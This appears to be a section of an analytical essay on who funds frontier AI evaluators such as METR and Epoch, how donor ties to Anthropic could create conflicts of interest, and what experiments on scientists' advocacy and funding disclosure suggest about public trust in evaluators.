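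### Who funds the tests in system cards

Funding across the whole field is also concentrated. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, meaning the company had tested its own model. Outside organizations ran the other 166 or so, just over two per system card.

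The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different companies' system cards, and some had received money from a company whose models they helped evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplied much of the funding. Some repetition would happen by chance in a small field with a few big donors, but the researchers found significantly more than random allocation would produce.

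The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so hidden ties could make the real concentration higher. Citation counts give a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month of expert testing, and they don't show whether funders changed any result. The figures do suggest that two outside evaluations of the same model may not be fully independent, since the evaluators may share a donor. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences both support METR and Epoch, which is relevant when the two evaluators agree.

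### Donors who own Anthropic shares

Evaluators who want to avoid company money have usually turned to safety philanthropy, but that money has never been fully separate from the companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of Coefficient Giving's work, and Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy includes Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round. These donors wanted AI to be safe and thought a safety-minded company would help, so they came to own part of an AI company while also funding its critics.

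Anthropic's success has made this more important. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the company's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, and it values the pledge at up to $37.8 billion. The essay isn't always reliable on numbers, and says the pledge is about seven times the $336 million it says Coefficient Giving had distributed, when it is more than 100 times that amount. The pledge may now be worth far more, because the essay's estimate predates Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Many other employees also own shares and want to give some of their wealth to AI safety.

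A donor's investments can create a conflict of interest even if the donor never asks for a favorable report. Suppose a charitable fund owns $1 billion of Anthropic shares and gives evaluators 5% of its value each year, or $50 million. If one evaluator publishes an alarming report on Anthropic and the share price falls by 10%, the fund loses $100 million and the next year's grants fall by $5 million. The fund and the evaluators can be sincere about safety and still lose money when an evaluator finds a serious danger at Anthropic.

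The donors may also share views. Someone who has worked at Anthropic for years is likely to think that building powerful AI carefully is better than not building it, and may prefer evaluators who help companies do that over groups that want them to stop. An evaluator might learn which kind of work attracts the next grant without ever receiving a threat or even a complaint.

METR's ban on gifts from company employees deals with the most direct version of this problem. As worded on METR's donation page, the rule covers gifts that employees make or direct, but it doesn't obviously cover former employees who kept their shares or investors who never worked at the company. If an Anthropic employee gave money to a pooled fund without saying where it should go, and the fund's manager chose METR, the employee would not have directed the gift. METR could ask pooled funds how much of their money comes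 from people with large holdings in AI companies, and publish the answer.

Having donors sell their Anthropic shares would help more than any rule about job titles. Once a donor has sold them and put the proceeds into something unrelated, a harsh report on Anthropic no longer reduces what the donor can give. Selling should be easier now that the shares trade publicly. The donor's friendships and opinions would remain, though evaluators have always had donors with opinions.

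Anthropic's wealth may not make evaluators timid. Its employees disagree with one another, and some of the most worried may want the harshest evaluators. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices and is funded mainly by Tallinn, is a small test case. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Anthropic consistently ranks first in SaferAI's ratings, which looks suspicious, but that SaferAI has also cut Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5. These facts don't settle whether the funding affects the ratings, since Anthropic could deserve both its rank and the cuts.

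METR is a stronger example because it keeps more distance from Anthropic's money. On 5 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, it criticized the company for understating how much AI was speeding up its research. An evaluator afraid of hurting Anthropic's value would have had good reason to wait.

Critics have predicted that evaluators outside Anthropic's circle will grow more slowly than those inside it, and that groups calling for binding limits on AI will do worst. The $71 million committed to METR counts against the first prediction so far, though nobody can judge that prediction properly without knowing who made the commitments. The second is easier to check over the next few years. Researchers could compare the growth of safety groups that want legal limits on AI companies with that of groups that mostly advise the companies, and see how much of the difference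 comes from donors who hold Anthropic shares.

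## How audiences judge an evaluator

Epoch AI expects that it would lose readers if it took sides. METR expects to keep its reputation as a neutral expert while recommending safeguards in a dry tone. Researchers have tested similar expectations about climate scientists, the journal *Nature* and drug companies. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies what an AI evaluator advocates, or who funds it, and measures how much people trust it. Studies from those other fields are therefore the best guide, though some of their findings apply to AI evaluators much better than others.

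### Scientists who recommend policies

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University invented a climate expert called Dave Wilson. They showed 1,235 Americans his biography and a Facebook post promoting an interview he had given. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes the sample as nationally representative. The post came in six versions. In the mildest, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million. In others, he weighed the risks and benefits of several policies, or urged action without saying which action. In the strongest, he called either for limits on emissions from coal power plants or for more nuclear plants.

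Wilson's credibility fell only in the version about nuclear power, according to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers. The drop was slight, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

This is good news for scientists with opinions, but the experiment could have missed a modest loss. If the six groups were equal, each had about 206 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of that size, the difference has to be at least

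2.8 × √(2 ÷ 206) ≈ 0.28 standard deviations

A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary, and 0.28 of one is a small but real effect. Participants saw only a single post, not the interview itself. Wilson was an older white man, and the researchers suspected that a woman or a nonwhite scientist might have had less freedom. Most importantly for METR and Epoch, he spoke only for himself, and Eos notes that people might react differently to an institution.

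The same research group then tried other subjects. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) asked 2,453 American adults to judge a scientist who spoke about flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather. The scientist either gave only information or also proposed a solution, which was controversial or uncontroversial. The researchers later found errors in their data and published new estimates in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019). Compared with giving only information, proposing a controversial solution to flu lowered credibility by 0.38 on their measure, while proposing an uncontroversial one raised it by 0.22. A controversial solution raised credibility by 0.26 for severe weather and made almost no difference for climate change (−0.01). People's guesses about the scientist's motive explained part of the pattern, especially whether they thought the scientist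 wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

Describing a danger without recommending a response can also affect how people see a scientist. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues* tested the prediction that people would see a scientist as more conservative for discussing the risks of marijuana, and more liberal for discussing the risks of climate change, than for discussing flu or storms. It found that such communication does influence how people see a scientist's politics and credibility. If AI risk became a partisan issue, METR could lose some of its reputation for neutrality by publishing a Frontier Risk Report, even one without recommendations.

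In surveys, most people don't object to scientists taking positions. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and 19% disagreed that they should communicate their findings to politicians. But people who already trusted scientists were much more supportive of such engagement, and right-leaning and conservative people tended to disapprove of it. The question also didn't name a policy, so people who support advocacy may have been thinking of policies they agree with, and may feel differently about scientists advocating a nuclear plant.

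### Taking a side in an election

*Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in October 2020. In summer 2021, Zhang showed half of 4,260 American adults a summary of the endorsement, while the other half read about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Both groups then said how much they trusted *Nature* to be well informed and to be unbiased.

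Among Trump supporters, trust that *Nature* was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and trust that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. In a bell-shaped distribution, a drop of 0.85 moves someone from the middle to about the bottom fifth. Biden supporters' trust rose by 0.11 and 0.05 on the same two measures, and only the first gain was statistically significant. The gap between the two groups' trust that *Nature* was well informed grew to about three and a half times its original size.

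The loss of trust also affected which sources people chose. Zhang offered participants articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news sites about how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19. In the comparison group, 37% of Trump supporters asked for the *Nature* article. The share was 14 percentage points lower among Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement. Trust in American scientists in general also fell, though by much less, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

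An evaluator can use these estimates to ask what kind of audience would make taking sides worthwhile. Each Biden supporter gained 0.108 and each Trump supporter lost 0.854 in trust that *Nature* was informed. Average trust in a mixed audience would therefore hold steady only if it contained

0.854 ÷ 0.108 ≈ 8

Biden supporters for every Trump supporter. A US Senate subcommittee is nothing like that.

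Zhang explains the difference from Kotcher's findings using climate scientist Simon Donner's continuum of scientists' public statements, which runs from pure science to advocacy. The more a statement depends on the speaker's values, the greater the professional risk. Telling people how to vote is near the advocacy end, and supporting limits on coal plants is some way short of it. METR's call for companies to disclose incidents would also be well short of it, and Epoch's "if you want a narrow rule, raise the threshold" would be very close to pure science.

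Milder political signals also reduce credibility. In *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024), 1,700 Americans rated invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real tweets. Strong Republicans were rated 39% less credible than neutral academics, and strong Democrats 11% less. For moderates the differences were 9% and 7%. A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. A group of 135 journalists, many of them liberal, rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and Democrats about 5% less, though the difference for Democrats was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

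The tweets matter for Epoch, which encourages its employees to share their opinions. An employee who posts about AI policy is unlikely to face a penalty like the one for strong Republicans, but may face one if a party takes up the subject. Alabrese and colleagues also found that some people trusted economists less for merely sharing research that went against their views on a politically charged topic. But 128 scientists they surveyed expected a larger penalty than the public actually imposed. Researchers who, by Barnes's account, hold back criticism of AI companies to seem neutral may be overestimating the penalty in a similar way, though nobody has measured this.

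### Disclosing who paid

In the best-known experiment on funding, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American internists summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. Of the 503 internists they approached, 269 took part. The summaries varied in how well the trial was designed and in who had paid for it. The funder was one of the 12 largest drug companies or the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or was not named.

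Doctors gave trials credit for good methods, but at every level of quality they discounted trials that a company had paid for. Compared with trials that named no funder, the odds that doctors rated an industry trial as more rigorous were 0.63 times as high, and the odds that they were more willing to prescribe the drug were 0.68 times as high. Compared with NIH trials, the odds that they were willing to prescribe were 0.52 times as high, so if half of doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH trial, about a third would do so after an identical company trial. Of the three kinds of trial, doctors had the most confidence in those labeled as NIH-funded, NEJM Clinician reports.

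The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* gives a reason such a discount could be sensible. Some faults, such as withheld data, unpublished failures and ghostwritten text, can't be seen in a finished paper. If these are more common in company trials, a reader who sees two equally good summaries should trust the company's less. Nobody knows how much less, and according to the same article, other funders may have interests of their own.

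Two European experiments found no such discount. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave each of 354 French general practitioners one summary of a real company-funded trial. The doctors rated their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10. Compared with doctors who saw no funder, those who saw the funder's name were 0.2 points more confident, and those who also saw the researchers' financial ties were 0.4 points less confident. Chance could easily explain either difference. The experiment was designed to detect only large effects, so it may have missed a small one.

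Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, surveyed 395 Dutch psychiatrists about a trial of an invented drug. The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility 4.64 out of 10 when it disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't. Yet they strongly agreed (8.0 out of 10 on average) that a drug company can influence results.

The studies' designs may explain part of their disagreement. Each American doctor read three summaries with different funders and could compare them, while the French and Dutch doctors each read one, with the funder named in a line at the bottom. Readers are probably more influenced by a funding label when something next to it draws their attention to it. Epoch's disclosure that OpenAI funded FrontierMath could therefore have little effect on someone who looks up a single score, but a large effect on someone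 who has just read a headline about the secrecy. Disclosure gives careful readers the information they need, but an evaluator can't count on readers to adjust correctly for the funding.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

The findings on policy advice apply fairly well here. METR's recommendations on testing methods and disclosure resemble the uncontroversial solutions in these experiments, and probably do little harm to its credibility with the general public. A call to pause AI development would be closer to the nuclear plant recommendation. The election results apply less directly, since neither organization endorses candidates and US law forbids charities like METR to do so. They are more useful as a warning of what could happen if people came to see evaluation as one party's project.

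Views of AI scientists have not clearly split along political lines yet. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, used a national panel of American adults to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents thought worst of AI scientists, mainly because they believed that AI science was causing unintended consequences. But their politics predicted their views of AI scientists much less well than their views of climate scientists. An evaluator that warns about unintended consequences may even benefit from this concern. However, the panel covers 2023 to 2025, and AI has since become more politically contentious.

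Surprise probably matters too. Zhang asked participants beforehand whether they thought *Nature* had endorsed anyone. Trump supporters who thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure there had been one. This suggests that an evaluator with declared aims would lose less trust by making a policy recommendation than one that has promised to make none. Readers already know that METR wants to avoid catastrophe. If Epoch endorsed a bill, it would shock the people who rely on its promise, and the damage to their trust would grow with each year it had stayed neutral.

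Silence also offers limited protection, because others can give an organization a political label it never chose. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. Those who had read that the chatbot was politically biased were harder to persuade. The experiment was about chatbots, not evaluators, but the same effect could easily apply to an evaluator whose critics call it a front for a movement.

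The biggest gap is that most of these experiments recruited ordinary adults and exposed them to one message. The readers who matter most to METR are legislative staff, company safety teams, journalists and other researchers, who see its work repeatedly and can sometimes check it. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes credibility with the public from credibility with peers, since only peers can really assess whether the work is objective. METR's peers argue about its tasks and its human timings, and may be much less interested in a policy recommendation.

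An experiment could fill this gap at a modest cost. Participants would all see the same finding about an AI model, attributed to an invented evaluator. The evaluator would make no recommendations, ask for disclosure or call for a pause, and would either take its money from a safety foundation or not name its donors, which makes six groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people, or 392 if d is 0.2. The experiment would therefore need about 2,350 people. Looking at Republicans and Democrats separately would take about 4,700, slightly more than Zhang recruited. There are too few legislative staff for this design, but each of them could rate several invented evaluators, as Alabrese and colleagues' participants did with academics.

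### How readers have taken Epoch and METR

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper in favor of outside audits, cites polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to both company self-assessment and direct government testing. That preference is for independent experts in general, and the people who know the field best disagree about whether METR and Epoch are independent.

Political critics see the donors as part of a campaign. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and described a billionaire-backed network of advisers in Washington. Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was accusing a company, not an evaluator,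 of bending rules to its own advantage, but White House officials who distrust the existing evaluators also object to their closeness to the leading companies.

Some supporters of AI safety have nearly the opposite worry. In an online discussion among effective altruists, one person asked whether METR was the "independent, external organization" that Anthropic had promised would check its models, and pointed to Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president and Open Philanthropy's grant to METR's parent organization. Someone replied that it wasn't accurate to call METR independent, but that no other organization was better placed. They seem to have meant independence from the whole social circle around AI safety, which hardly anybody with the right skills would have.

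Both groups of critics distrust an evaluator's ties to Anthropic, but they fear opposite results. Sacks's allies expect the evaluator to exaggerate the danger, because alarm helps the case for regulation, while the safety supporters expect it to understate the danger at Anthropic, because alarm hurts the company. No single finding can therefore satisfy both groups. When METR criticized Anthropic in November 2026 for understating how much AI was speeding up the company's research, it somewhat reassured the safety supporters and gave the political critics another reason for suspicion.

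Investors seem not to care much that METR shares a building in Berkeley with several AI safety groups, including the AI Futures Project one floor above. A New York Times article carried by The Star repeats the remark that METR's chart is holding up the global stock market, and calls it only a slight exaggeration. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, says in the article that the time horizons have "escaped containment from the Silicon Valley AI community".

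An evaluator's motives matter most to readers who can't test its claims, and least when later results will test the claims anyway. An investor who wants to know whether METR's trend line will predict the next model finds out within months, but a senator deciding on a bill may never find out whether METR left out anything that mattered. Governments fall in between. The EU and UK governments have hired Epoch for technical work, where they can compare its estimates with their own, but neither has asked it to decide what the rules should be.

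### Three different accusations about money

Critics who say that "Coefficient Giving funds it" or "it's all Anthropic money" may be making any of three claims, and different evidence is relevant to each. They may mean that the funder dictates results, that the funder decides which people and subjects get money without touching any result, or only that the funder's name shows which side the organization is on.

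| Accusation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The funder dictates results | Contracts that let the funder edit or block findings; higher scores for the funder's models than other testers give them | Published findings that hurt the funder; other testers getting the same numbers |
| The funder selects staff and subjects | Research that follows earmarked grants; hiring from one circle; promising projects that no donor would support | Research that no donor asked for; staff who openly disagree about AI |
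| The funder signals a side | Readers trusting the same finding less once they learn who paid | Readers on opposite sides relying on the findings equally |

Medicine shows that the first accusation can be true. Company-funded drug trials more often report favorable conclusions than other trials do, and documents that came out in lawsuits revealed that companies had reported results selectively, as Buffel du Vaure and colleagues recount. A similar comparison would work for AI. Let E be the evaluator's score for a model and O the score from an independent tester. The evaluator's lean toward its funder is

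(E − O for the funder's models) − (E − O for other companies' models)

Suppose an evaluator scores its funder's models 5 points higher than an independent tester does, and all other models 3 points higher. The 3-point gap doesn't suggest favoritism because it may come from a different testing method, but the funder's extra 2 points might. Private benchmarks prevent this comparison unless the owner lets a second tester run the problems in confidence, as Epoch could for FrontierMath.

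Epoch can answer the first accusation fairly well for its published work. It gave OpenAI's o3 a much lower score than OpenAI had announced, and Coefficient Giving has no model for Epoch to favor. It can't do the same for its unpublished consulting. METR takes no fees from the companies, so for METR the accusation is about access. Companies have been able to edit, redact or veto some of its reports, and METR's best answer is its newer right to say what they removed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) includes a chapter on using a common fund to separate who pays from who evaluates. That would help against dictated results, but not against selection by whoever runs the fund.

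Selection is the most plausible accusation and the hardest to test, because every individual result can be correct. For example, ten honest groups might estimate how many months AI abilities take to double and get answers from 3 to 12, one month apart, with an average of 7.5. Suppose a funder who worries about fast progress renews funding for only the five groups with the shortest estimates, perhaps sincerely believing that they do the best work. The average in the next round of publications would be 5 months, though no group has changed its estimate.

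*Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives some evidence that selection on this scale could happen. It reports that Coefficient Giving now designs new organizations and recruits their founders, as well as choosing among applicants, and that only a few dozen people worldwide make AI safety grants, many of them junior. The founder of Coordinal Research, a safety project whose $1 million request Coefficient Giving declined, described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The founder isn't a neutral witness, but the description fits the funding figures.

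AI companies, like funders, can influence which evaluators exist, even without paying any of them. Access to models, legal protection and institutional standing all affect who can do consequential evaluations, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Evaluators from poorer countries are consistently underrepresented. Developers control access to their models, and researchers who probe them without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats, so some scholars have called for a legal safe harbor.

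METR has a weak answer to criticism of its hiring. In one online exchange, a critic who had spent years around AI safety recognized about half the names on METR's staff list and named fourteen of them. Barnes replied that only two or three had held full-time technical jobs in the field before joining, and conceded that a first version of this claim had been too strong. Both counts may be right, but the critic's is the better measure of selection, since people can absorb a movement's assumptions at a summer fellowship as well as in a job. METR could say that people who worry about loss of control are the ones who apply to study it, and that its new donors, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, come from outside the usual network. It could strengthen its answer by hiring a few people who think its fears are exaggerated.

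Epoch does better on staff, since former employees have founded both Apollo and Mechanize. It does worse on its choice of subjects, because one donor supplies nearly all its listed gifts and sometimes pays for a particular project. Epoch could publish a list of the projects it wanted to do but couldn't fund. If most of them concerned the benefits of AI or the costs of regulating it, that would suggest that funding skews which subjects Epoch studies, which readers couldn't learn by checking its data.

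The accusation that an evaluator's funder signals which side it is on concerns how readers see the evaluator, so better research can't refute it. Doctors in Kesselheim's study gave less credence to company-funded trials even when the methods were excellent. A commenter quoted in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* thought it would be easy to portray groups that take AI-derived money as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". The essay makes this kind of complaint about SaferAI's safety ratings. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating method, and SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. The essayist thinks this arrangement would be a problem even if every rating were fair.

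METR and Epoch can weaken this impression but not remove it. METR has weakened it by finding donors that critics don't associate with AI safety. Epoch has relied on its promise of neutrality, but not everyone knows about it. When Mechanize launched, commentators were still describing Epoch as a safety or governance group.

### Signs that a reader can check

A reader who doubts an evaluator could start by looking for results it would rather not have found. Readers already find such results more credible to some extent. The Dutch psychiatrists gave a trial 5.10 out of 10 for credibility when the new drug did no better than an existing one, and 4.29 when the new drug did better. People also doubt that researchers would publish unwelcome results. In a survey described in *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, 53% of Americans agreed that scientists give the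 public unbiased conclusions, and many were unsure what scientists would do with findings that went against their own interests.

An unwelcome result makes an evaluator more credible only if it is unwelcome to the people the evaluator is suspected of favoring. METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down is good evidence against the suspicion that it exaggerates AI progress to serve the safety movement. It isn't evidence about whether METR is lenient with companies that give it access. To judge that, a reader would look at METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Because readers reward inconvenient findings, an evaluator could also publish a few harmless ones to appear neutral. Registering tests before running them would make this harder, since outsiders could then see which results were never published. Tijdink and colleagues warn from experience in medicine that registration isn't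 enough, and say researchers should also release original protocols and individual patient data.

Readers can next look for open data. They needn't be able to analyse the data themselves, as long as a hostile expert could. METR's release of its results allowed statisticians and an anonymous blogger to find real weaknesses in the time horizon, which is a much better sign than a perfect record that nobody could examine. Outsiders can check far less of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, because Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence. Readers therefore have less reason to rely on it than on the time horizons, however honest METR is.

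People often confuse reanalysis with replication. Both reanalyses of METR's graph used METR's tasks and human timings. They could catch a bad statistical model, but if the tasks are unrealistic, every reanalysis will have the same problem. A replication would need other people to write new tasks, time new testers and run the models again. This is expensive and therefore rare, so agreement between evaluators with separate tests and separate donors is valuable. Agreement between METR and Epoch is worth less when Epoch is only republishing METR's figures.

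Funder diversity is easy to overrate, because a long list of donors can hide one large one. A better measure is the effective number of funders,

N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … )

where each s is one donor's share of the money. Four equal donors give an N of 4. If one of the four gives 85% and the others 5% each, N is about 1.4. Epoch's listed donations give about 1.1, so its donors amount to little more than one. Nobody can do this sum for METR, because it names donors without saying what each gave. Even a high N can mislead when several funds draw on the same fortune, as Jaan Tallinn's own gifts and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's do.

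Audiences can also judge an evaluator by how it treats its critics. In Cologna and colleagues' survey, people rated scientists 4.02 out of 5 for competence but 3.33 for openness, and only 42% thought scientists paid attention to others' views. METR has listed the flaws in its human timings on the same web page as its best-known graph. Epoch took about two months to reply publicly about Mechanize, and it disclosed OpenAI's funding only after OpenAI allowed it to. Readers can check how long an evaluator takes to publish its next correction, and whether the correction appears where people saw the original mistake.
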